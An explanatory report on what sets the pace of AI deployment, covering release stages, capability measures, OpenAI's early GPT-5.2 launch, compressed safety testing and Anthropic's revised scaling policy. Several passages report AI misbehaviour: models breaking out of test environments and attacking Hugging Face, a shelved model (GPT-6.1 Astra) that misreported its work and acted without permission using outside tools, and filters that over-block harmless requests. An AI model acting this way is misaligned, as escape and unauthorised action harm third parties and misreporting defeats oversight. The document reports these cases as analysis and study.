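# Who sets the pace of AI deployment: companies, governments, open developers and the public

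## What the pace of deployment is and who can change it

The pace of AI deployment is the speed at which AI systems come into use, including inside the companies that build them. Release is the moment when a model becomes available to somebody outside the company that built it. Adoption is the spread of use among people and organisations after release. The frontier labs, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that build the most capable models of their time, choose most of the release dates that attract attention, but they do so under pressure. Rivals bring out competing models, governments ask for tests or restrict sales, investors want revenue, and some developers give their models away permanently. Whether any of these pressures changes a release date is harder to establish than the frequent talk of an "AI race" suggests.

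### From training to everyday use

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, went through most of the stages that affect the pace of deployment, starting with training. Training a frontier model takes a great deal of money, specialised chips and electricity, so investors, chip makers and power companies have most of their influence at this stage, before the public has heard of the model. More money or an early delivery of chips can bring a training run forward, while a delay in connecting a data centre to the grid can hold it back. Governments can also influence this stage through planning permission and export controls on chips. Outsiders mostly have to guess at their effect on any single model, because labs rarely announce when they plan to start or finish training.

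Next, the lab's own staff use the model. Anthropic's release announcement, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), reports that during testing the model helped the company's engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, dates its observations of an early version to 23 September. A model close to the final one therefore existed at least 47 days before the public could use it.

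Executives control internal deployment almost alone, and outsiders cannot see how far the models a lab uses itself are ahead of those it sells. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists a review that comes before internal deployment. The company also judges that catastrophic harm from certain kinds of misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its makers did not intend, is more likely to come from use within the company than from outside use. If Anthropic is right, the most important date for this kind of harm is when internal use begins, which newspapers do not report.

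An outside evaluator may look at the model before release, but usually on the lab's terms. For the previous version, in September, Anthropic gave METR ten business days of access, 212 benchmark scores, answers to a questionnaire and an interview. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary before METR signed off on it. An evaluator in this position can publish a worrying finding but cannot set the release date.

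Limited release gives selected users access before, or instead of, everyone else. Google gave selected users earlier access to Gemini 4 Carbon, which it announced on 28 October 2026 and released first to a group of cyber defenders, people who find and repair security holes. Google was also taking part in the US government's voluntary testing of models before release, and it promised everyone else access "as soon as possible", with no date, according to TrustList's software directory entry, *Gemini 4 Carbon*. On 10 November, thirteen days after the announcement, Google opened the model to developers, businesses and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). Consumers needed a subscription that starts at $100 a month in the US (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*).

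Anthropic divides access by user. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model with different safeguards. Anybody can use Fable, but organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply to use Mythos. These safeguards are partly a substitute for delay. Anthropic explains in its *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 versions that it chose a wide safety margin for Fable's cybersecurity filters, which therefore block some harmless requests, while it works on making them more accurate. It released the model with imprecise filters instead of waiting for better ones. A release date alone doesn't show this choice, so it should come with a note of who got the model and what the model would do for them.

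A lab's executives decide when to release a model to the general public, unless a government intervenes. Large customers can press for an earlier date, and a lab without enough chips to serve everyone may have to give users access in stages.

After that, users and employers make the decisions, though the lab can still influence them. Google offered Carbon at $2 per million input tokens (the word fragments labs use to measure text) and set the price to double on 1 December, which gives customers a reason to start early. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* that Google released another model, Gemini 4 Neon, eight days after opening Carbon to the public, and replaced an older model with it in the Gemini app. A subscriber can change models this way without choosing to. An employer takes much longer if it has to renegotiate a contract, retrain its staff or satisfy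 a regulator.

Once a developer publishes an open-weight model's trained parameters, anyone can download and run them, and nobody can recall them. An executive or official who wants to change the release date has to act before then. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months, which limits how long a closed lab can keep a capability out of circulation by delaying its own release.

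### Capability, releases and adoption move at different speeds

Someone who complains that AI is moving too fast may be referring to how quickly capability grows, how often labs release models, or how quickly people adopt them. Each can change without the others changing.

Epoch AI, a research institute, measures capability by merging the results of many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch sets the scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, from August 2025. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without this technique improved by 6 points a year. Claude Fable 5 held the record in June 2026 with 162, and Epoch's newsletter of 11 November put Fable 5.2 at 174. The rise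 of between 11 and 12 points in five months is about twice what the trend would have given. However, each score has a margin of error, and Fable 5's range of 159 to 166 includes the score of the previous record holder.

A second estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which evaluators spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing staff and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's blog post *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the main figures. METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. When METR counted models from every developer, the speed-up on benchmarks was only 1.4 times. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps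 80 per cent of Anthropic's current acceleration.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Because of this competitive concern, outsiders can read the conclusion but cannot check much of the reasoning behind it. Measurement is also getting harder for technical reasons, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update on public models two weeks later.

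Some companies release new models only weeks apart. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) counts four Google models in the seven weeks to 18 November. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Claude Opus 5.5, from another product line, three weeks later. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the newer model matched or beat Fable 5.1 on many tests. But a new model may bring very little new capability. Neon scored one point more than Carbon on Artificial Analysis' index, and its main advantages were that it cost about 17 per cent less per task and took about 40 per cent less time. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored slightly below GPT-5 on Epoch's scale.

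Counting only the models that set a record on that scale is more informative. Epoch AI lists six in the twelve months from September 2024 and seven in the eight months from October 2025 to June 2026. The records came faster but were smaller, averaging about 1.8 points compared with 2.7 before, so the yearly gain hardly changed up to the summer of 2026. The autumn scores suggest that capability growth has since sped up too, but a few months of data are not enough to be sure.

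No single measure captures AI adoption. Census Bureau survey figures, which Fortune reported in December 2026, show a quarter of US businesses using AI, with the share above 60 per cent among computing and publishing firms. Gallup surveys employees instead, and in the third quarter of 2026, 53 per cent said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, while 16 per cent said they used it every day. The wide gap between those two answers is a reason to be cautious about any headline number for "use". These figures show how widespread use is, but measuring its pace requires at least two readings. Fortune describes the rise as gradual.

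The distinction matters for anyone who wants to slow AI down. If a government review delayed every public release by thirty days, labs could still train and use new models in the meantime. Capability might grow as fast as before, and the delay might not show up in the Gallup figures.

### Institutions as the brake

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, would expect adoption to trail capability like this. They think that AI will transform society and that capability will keep improving quickly, but that the pace of the transformation depends more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in the models. Their essay announces a new research organisation and contrasts its position with those of two other camps. One camp expects superintelligence to remove every obstacle, a view they find among many AI chief executives and, to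 their surprise, among some of the industry's strongest critics. The other treats existing professions and rules as fixed and wants the technology to fit around them.

Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but new drugs still need clinical trials, which take years. People who point this out tend to stop there, but Kapoor and colleagues think somebody now has to ask whether drug testing itself could go faster. Two of the three, Narayanan and Kapoor, had developed the basis for this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. In it, they compared AI with electricity and the internet, which they count as "normal" even though both changed a great deal.

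This is a persuasive account of when most employers will feel the effects of AI, and the survey figures fit it. It works less well where no institution has to change. A criminal who wants to break into a hospital's network does not have to wait for a procurement department, which is presumably why Google gave Carbon to defenders first. A frontier lab can also start using its own model the day it is ready, and if METR's guess is anywhere near right, that use already accounts for most of the acceleration at Anthropic.

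In answer to the second point, Kapoor and colleagues say they see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their own tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that frontier AI agents had produced. METR's estimate is about well-specified tasks, so both findings can be true. The disagreement is about how much of AI research consists of well-specified tasks or can be turned into them.

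The argument has very little to do with release dates. A hospital that needs five years to reorganise its wards will need that long whether the model came out in September or November. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to stay widely available and put much of their effort into what society does afterwards, but they grant that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time. The slowness of institutions does not settle who can gain that time or which date they would have to move. That depends on labs, governments and open developers.

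### Four questions about a moved date

Four questions help to test a claim that a rival, a ministry or a protest changed the timing of an AI system's deployment.

1. What date had the developer planned?
2. What moved it, and by how much?
3. Who could have decided otherwise?
4. Did the public have any part in the decision?

Outsiders often have no way to find out when a company planned to release a model. Google promised access to Carbon "as soon as possible" and delivered it thirteen days later, and nobody outside the company can tell whether that was early or late. The government's tests may have delayed Carbon, Anthropic's release of Fable 5.2 the day before may have sped it up, or Google may have planned on thirteen days from the start.

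A decision about timing is a choice rather than a constraint if whoever made it could have decided otherwise. A chief executive who blames competition for an early launch still had a choice, because the company could have waited and lost some sales, whereas a company under a binding order has to comply. The public takes part in the decision, rather than just buying the product, when citizens or their representatives discuss the timing and have some means of changing it, such as a law, a vote or a citizens' panel whose advice somebody has to answer.

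A reported motive is weaker evidence than a changed release date. Executives, officials and anonymous employees all explain why a company acted as it did, and each has a stake in the explanation. A lab can present the same delay as caution to a regulator and as a chip shortage to its customers, and both may be true. A company also gives up little by stating a reason, but it loses sales or testing time when it moves a date, and anyone who knows the original date can confirm the change.

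Still, a release date alone does not show why a company chose it. Epoch AI's list gives 5 February 2026 as the release date for both OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The companies may have been reacting to each other, or each may have settled on the date months earlier without considering the other. Determining which happened requires a plan recorded before the schedule changed, and preferably an order, a contract or an internal memo that explains why the company abandoned that plan.

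## OpenAI brings forward GPT-5.2 in December 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, probably one to three weeks earlier than it had planned. Unusually, journalists reported the original timing before the launch. According to TMTPost's *OpenAI Reportedly Accelerates GPT-5.2 Release Following CEO's 'Code Red' Alert*, the technology site The Verge reported on 5 December, citing people familiar with OpenAI's plans, that the company had moved the release from later that month to 9 December. Newswav's *OpenAI rushes out new AI model after ‘code red’ declared* puts the original date in late December.

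### From Gemini 3 to GPT-5.2

Google released its Gemini 3 model on 18 November and put it into Search and many other products on the first day. Gemini already had 650 million monthly users, according to *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025). ChatGPT was still well ahead, with 800 million weekly users, but Gemini 3 led several public rankings of AI models. In late November Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned staff to expect "rough vibes" and "temporary economic headwinds".

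On Monday 1 December, Altman sent staff another memo, declaring a "code red". The news site The Information reported its contents, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) confirmed the main points with its own sources. Altman asked for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT and told staff to delay other projects, including advertising and autonomous agents. He also promised a new reasoning model the following week, which he said beat Gemini 3 in OpenAI's own evaluations.

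BGR's *ChatGPT's Big GPT-5.2 Upgrade Expected This Week* noted that the 9 December date was provisional, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 two days after it. On launch day, Altman told CNBC that Gemini 3 had hurt OpenAI's figures less than it had feared, Reuters reported. GPT-5.2 came out 29 days after GPT-5.1. By 9to5Mac's release dates, GPT-5.1 had come out 97 days after GPT-5.

### What the memo changed

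Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the code red had been useful but was "not the reason [GPT-5.2] is coming out this week in particular". She said OpenAI had worked on the model for many months, and other executives added that outside testers, including Notion and Zoom, had used it for several weeks. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, notes that OpenAI must therefore have finished the model before Altman declared the code red.

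Most of this is compatible with OpenAI having moved the launch forward, since a company can spend months building a model and still decide near the end to release it two weeks sooner. Only Simo's remark about "this week in particular" conflicts with the press reports, and the order of events partly supports her. Altman was already promising the model for the following week when he declared the code red, so OpenAI had probably chosen that week before the staff read the memo.

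The remaining explanation is Gemini 3, which had been out for thirteen days by then. Simo told reporters not to treat GPT-5.2 as a direct response to Google's model, but The Verge's sources described it as OpenAI's first response. Google's release probably led OpenAI to launch a nearly finished model earlier than planned. But the original late-December date comes from anonymous sources, and confirming that the launch was moved up would require OpenAI's own schedule.

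Some employees reportedly asked the company to delay the release to improve the model, according to *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*, a TechCrunch article. If so, the executives knew they could wait and chose not to. Waiting would have left Gemini 3 at the top of the rankings for a few more weeks, but no reported law or contract required a December launch. The public had no part in the decision. The employees' reported concern was quality rather than a lack of safety tests, and Simo said that OpenAI releases a model only when it is confident that staff have followed the safety protocols.

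The code red also delayed work on advertising and agents so that staff and computing power could go to ChatGPT. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, said its purpose was to improve chosen areas faster, Fortune (2025) reported, and Simo called it a way to decide what the company could "deprioritize". Competition with Google brought one launch forward partly by delaying others, so anyone who looked only at GPT-5.2 would overestimate how much OpenAI had sped up overall.

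Altman had reacted similarly to a competitor that January. After the Chinese company DeepSeek brought out an impressive model, he said he would move up some releases, Fortune (2025) also reported.

### Google's own code red

OpenAI had put Google under the same pressure three years earlier, when it released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, declared a code red because he feared for the future of Search. Google already had its own chatbot in development, and its researchers had invented the transformer, the design on which modern language models depend.

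Pichai explained the delay in a 2025 interview that Goldman quotes. He said Google's chatbot had not reached a standard that people would have accepted from Google, and that "in a different world" the company would probably have launched it a few months later. Pichai is a chief executive recalling a race his company lost, so his account may favor Google. Still, it suggests that a company with a reputation to protect held back a product over its quality, and that a smaller rival with less to lose launched first.

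### When the tests have to fit the date

An early launch is not necessarily less safe if the developer has finished its tests. No published evidence shows that OpenAI cut safety testing for GPT-5.2, but there are reports of reduced testing for models before and after it.

In the summer of 2023, OpenAI promised the White House that it would test new models rigorously. The next year, its leaders set a May launch date for GPT-4o. Some members of the safety team felt pressure to rush new tests for catastrophic risks, three people told The Washington Post. OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before the testing had begun.

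The tests took one week, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, and one of the anonymous sources said, "We basically failed at the process." The Decoder also reports that a representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, which is responsible for these tests, replied that the team had completed them, though in a compressed period. Both sides agree that time was short but disagree on whether the work was good enough. Leaders can still call off a launch after sending out the invitations, but sending them makes it harder for a tester to bring bad news.

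The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that shorter safety testing had become normal at OpenAI. The company had once allowed months for testing and now allowed days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023 and sometimes less than a week for newer models. One tester said this was a time for more caution.

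The comparison with GPT-4 may be a little unfair. A company that has tested several similar models can reuse its methods and automate part of the work, so shorter testing is not necessarily worse. But the newspaper's eight sources said the tests had also become less thorough and had fewer resources, according to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). When the publication Obsolete asked OpenAI about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the newly updated Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks.

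*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (The New York Times, 29 September 2026) reports the most direct link between a release date and a safety decision. Two employees emailed top executives that they were worried about how OpenAI monitored its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to the employees, the company added no further security measures. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and other organisations.

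Here the danger arose during testing, before any release. Better monitoring might not have prevented the attack, but OpenAI conceded in its technical report that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

杨 (2026), in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, a summary of the Times report for the Chinese site DoNews, includes a reply from OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri. He said that the company takes every safety report seriously, has internal channels for raising concerns and acts at once when outside researchers report security flaws. He accepted that it needed to improve faster and said it had slowed some of its research. Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of the security company Abundant Security, thought OpenAI's security was what one would expect from a lab that had grown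 very quickly and cared more about beating its competitors than about strengthening its infrastructure. A few days later, a former safety employee made a similar criticism of OpenAI's fast-paced culture, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

All of these accounts concern one company, and many come from people who were unhappy with it. Journalists also have little reason to write about tests that ran on schedule. Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed similar break-outs, so OpenAI's management cannot be the whole explanation. Even so, OpenAI's executives repeatedly treated the release date as fixed and expected testing and security to fit around it. The accounts of this span more than two years and different teams, and the company's replies do not refute it.

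### Why a few weeks matter to investors

OpenAI's finances help explain why two weeks in December seemed worth a code red. The company had made deals worth $1.4 trillion. Drawing on a Wall Street Journal report, Keegan's *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini* connects the code red to fears that OpenAI could not pay for these deals if ChatGPT fell out of favour. Goldman reported that OpenAI expected nearly $10 billion in revenue from ChatGPT in 2025 and was counting on raising another $100 billion. Even if the payments are spread over many years, a company in this position depends on investors believing it will keep growing. A subscriber can switch from ChatGPT to Gemini in a few minutes, and investors are likely to notice if many do.

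By September 2026 the sums were larger. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that companies will spend more than $7 trillion expanding AI over five years. To profit from that investment, the frontier labs have to outpace one another and keep their customers from leaving for open-weight models, which can be cheaper to run. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public at valuations in the trillions, and Mills argues that they need a steady supply of better models to justify those valuations.

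Her argument is plausible, because investors who buy at those prices are paying mostly for future growth, and a new model is the most visible sign of that growth. But she gives no example of a lab that changed a release date because of a stock market listing. The evidence for this pressure is about incentives, so it is weaker than the evidence about Google's effect on GPT-5.2.

In its leaked prospectus, Anthropic set out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion and warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. A company that sells shares has to disclose its risks, and doing so makes it harder to sue, so the warning is weak evidence that Anthropic would delay a model.

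Altman, by contrast, announced that OpenAI would postpone its own listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", which implies that public shareholders would make those decisions harder. OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Private investors also want a return, but they cannot sell their shares on an exchange as soon as a release is delayed. Postponing the listing may therefore have given Altman more freedom over release dates, although it was a smaller sacrifice than it would have been for a company with no other way to raise money.

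### A model that OpenAI held back

Competition can also give a company a reason to wait, since customers may leave if it sells them a bad model. One case that tests this is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to bring to ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October 2026. On 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model at all. In *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) calls this a rare case of a major developer dropping a new model for safety reasons.

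Astra could complete difficult tasks with less human help than earlier models, but it was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. It was also more likely to continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. In *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety concerns*, Sunil (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company has to balance keeping a model within its instructions against avoiding "laziness", meaning a model that gives up when a task becomes difficult. In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, Ray (2026) quotes a statement that Astra "didn't quite meet the bar".

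OpenAI had a commercial reason to cancel as well as a safety reason, because a business would not want to pay for an agent that conceals its mistakes. It had also spent the summer answering questions about the Hugging Face attack, and in August it had already delayed an Astra model while it reviewed its safety practices. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the decision came from fear of losing customers, fear of another incident, or sincere concern for safety. But OpenAI gave up a launch planned for the following weeks even though it had several strong competitors, so it could also have held GPT-5.2 back for two weeks.

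The executives who cancelled Astra could also have released it. Kate Devlin, a professor of AI and society at King's College London, objected that technology companies were still deciding for themselves what is safe, when regulators should be making that decision.

Google's experience suggests that customers forgive a bad release fairly quickly. After it released its first Gemini model in December 2023, people mocked its chatbot for historically inaccurate images, and Google admitted it had "missed the mark". Its AI summaries in Search included advice to eat glue and rocks. Less than two years after that first model, Gemini had 650 million monthly users and Altman declared a code red.

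Customers also can't easily punish some kinds of harm. They notice a chatbot's silly answers at once, but they can't see how long a lab spent testing for biological weapons risks. Legal penalties may come much later. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-5.2, a new lawsuit alleged that ChatGPT had contributed to a murder-suicide in Connecticut, and the company already faced several lawsuits over suicides. A careless developer may also harm people who never chose its product. Hugging Face, for example, had no say in how quickly OpenAI tested the models that attacked it.

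## Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone

For almost two and a half years, Anthropic had a written policy of stopping training or delaying releases if its safeguards were not ready. It withdrew that promise on 24 February 2026, mainly because of its competitors. The company argued that the world could end up less safe if it stopped and they carried on.

### The 2023 policy

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which used if-then rules, in September 2023. If a model passed a capability threshold, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards ready. It called these sets AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3, which it activated in May 2025, includes filters on questions and answers about chemical and biological weapons and stronger protection against theft of a model's trained parameters. When it announced the new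 version of the policy, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined because it hoped to understand such models better by the time it built them.

Anthropic committed in its scaling policy, in bold type on the second page, to pause training or delay deployment whenever its ability to build models "outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures" (quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, 2026). In May 2025, the company still described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections.

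The promise had exceptions, which Williams and Freund trace in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the research organisation GovAI. In 2023, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024, it widened the exception. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. If it did so, it would have to make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate.

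### Roadmaps, reports and recommendations

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite, says the old policy tried to do three jobs at once: set out what would make AI safe worldwide, provide a framework for assessing risk in public, and push one company to improve its safeguards. Version 3.0 has a separate part for each job.

The first part contains recommendations for the whole industry. For instance, once AI can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams, a developer should be able to make a strong argument that even a state-backed group could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require Security Level 4 on the think tank RAND's scale, which means protection against theft by states. Anthropic used to require this level of security of itself. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*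 (2026), the company writes of the recommendations as a whole that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic must publish Risk Reports every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significant additional risks. An outside reviewer must examine a report only if it covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has heavily redacted it.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals, usually with target dates. One was for Anthropic to become as good at finding ways around its own biological and chemical weapons filters as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic met this goal on 6 October 2026, ahead of its 1 January 2027 deadline, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports another goal, which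 is to produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by that date.

Anthropic does not have to delay anything if it misses one of these goals. Karnofsky expects public embarrassment, annoyed executives and bad performance reviews to be enough incentive, though he accepts that this is an open question.

### When Anthropic would still wait

Appendix A of the new policy describes three situations in which competitors affect what Anthropic must do.

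| Situation | What Anthropic must know | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic leads | It has a highly capable model or will imminently develop one, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | Delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed their overall level of safety, and delay as needed until it can |
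| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence shows that the safeguard is significantly better and would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The appendix has no row for a rival with weaker safeguards, although that situation motivated the rewrite. Anthropic may go ahead in that case. But if it believes the industry as a whole is creating a high risk, and justifies continuing partly by arguing that its own models add relatively little to it, its Risk Report must compare its safeguards with competitors'. The report must also describe the benefits of continuing and what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this reasoning plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, must approve the report.

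Anthropic's promise to wait while it is in the lead ends when it loses the lead, even if it has not yet made its safety argument. A competitor could therefore end the delay by catching up. A single careless developer at the frontier could just as easily cancel the second promise.

Anthropic can also go ahead when the evidence is unclear, because its promises apply only when it has clear or strong evidence about its rivals. Karnofsky defends this choice, arguing that if the company had to pause whenever it lacked proof that its competitors were being careful, it might have to take a very costly step that nobody thought was a good idea.

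Anthropic kept all three conditions in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and was still the current version on its website on 2 December. It added that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases. According to its version history, Anthropic had always been free to do so and was only making this clearer.

The definition of "highly capable" changed more. In February, it meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the rate of 2018 to 2024, into one. By July, a model could qualify if Anthropic's models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It could also qualify if the company observed or expected a doubling in the rate of AI progress that was plausibly due in large part to automated research and likely to lead to further acceleration. AI tools that only offset a slowdown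 from other causes are not enough.

On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold, based on the models it expected to build. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, it judged that this model fell short, though it called the assessment uncertain. Both statements can be true, as *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out. The first row of the appendix covers models that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so the company may now meet half of that condition. The other half is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind.

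### Would the weakest developer set the pace?

Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others continued without strong ones, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Careful developers would also lose their ability to do safety research and benefit the public. The company said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

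Nobody had tested whether rivals would carry on, because Anthropic had never paused under the policy. Karnofsky is confident they would. He says some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a pause as an opportunity, though he declines to name them. He therefore rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would prefer mutual restraint but each fears being the only one to hold back. If he is right, these companies don't want restraint, and Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors will rarely apply.

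There is some evidence that rivals follow Anthropic's example when doing so requires little sacrifice. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the 2023 policy, and Williams and Freund count eleven companies that have done so. But stopping a training run demands far more of a company than publishing a framework. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a rival may hold back a model for its own reasons, but not that it would follow Anthropic into a pause.

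Anthropic's chief executive has since weakened the claim that influence depends on staying at the frontier. In a footnote to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that a company that is not in the lead can still pull others towards better safety practices, though less powerfully. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. This requires Anthropic to be an attractive employer, but not to be in the lead. Amodei also concedes that being ahead accelerates the whole field.

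The effect of pausing alone depends on how long the pause lasts. Karnofsky thought that protecting models against state-backed attackers might require Anthropic to stop development for years, by which time it might well have lost its best researchers and much of its revenue. A two-month delay would hardly have the same effect. The argument in version 3.0 doesn't distinguish between long and short pauses. In November 2026 Anthropic did hold back the general release of new advanced models on its own, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

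A pause might be worthwhile despite its drawbacks if it persuaded governments to act. Williams and Freund think it would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously. Karnofsky expects that, in the current political climate, a pause would make the company look "deluded and over-alarmist" and help its rivals raise money and recruit. He also thinks a proposal to stop racing is most credible when it comes from the company in the lead.

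His best evidence is about biological weapons. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but it cannot show that the risk is high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are usually available by the time such studies finish. A company that paused on this evidence would struggle to convince a sceptical government. But the labs' release schedules are part of the problem, because slower releases would leave more time to gather evidence on each model.

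Applying the appendix also requires knowing which company leads. Anthropic knows no more about its rivals' unreleased models than other outsiders do, and it admits in the appendix that it will often lack enough information to tell whether a condition applies. In practice, Anthropic's executives would judge whether the company had a significant lead when deciding whether to delay their own product.

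### Similar clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI made its safeguards partly dependent on rivals in April 2025, when it updated its Preparedness Framework. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

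This resembles Anthropic's 2024 exception, but outsiders can verify a release more easily than a judgement that somebody is about to pass a threshold. In both cases the company started from strict requirements and could relax them in response to a rival. Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic has now reversed this order, starting from a lower level of protection and promising more only if other companies do the same or if it has a clear lead.

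Google DeepMind had taken much the same position a year earlier. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it recommended its safeguards for the industry as a whole and said its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

Because several labs have clauses like these, one release by a careless developer could loosen the rules at all of them, even if that developer has never published a safety policy.

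### Was the promise ever a constraint?

Many of Anthropic's critics had understood the old promise as a compromise in which the company could build dangerous technology because it had agreed in advance when to stop. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had encouraged this view in *RSPs are pauses done right*, which presented such policies as the concrete proposal that campaigners for a pause lacked. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wrote in a comment on Karnofsky's post that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment.

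Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI governance, objected that the whole point of a commitment is that people can rely on it when circumstances are unfavourable. He said that Anthropic had used the policy to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety and argue for voluntary rules at a time when governments were more willing to consider strict ones. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, disputed the last charge, saying the aim had been to get such rules into law. But he accepted that the company and many of its staff, himself included, had shown poor judgement in making the commitments sound much firmer than they were.

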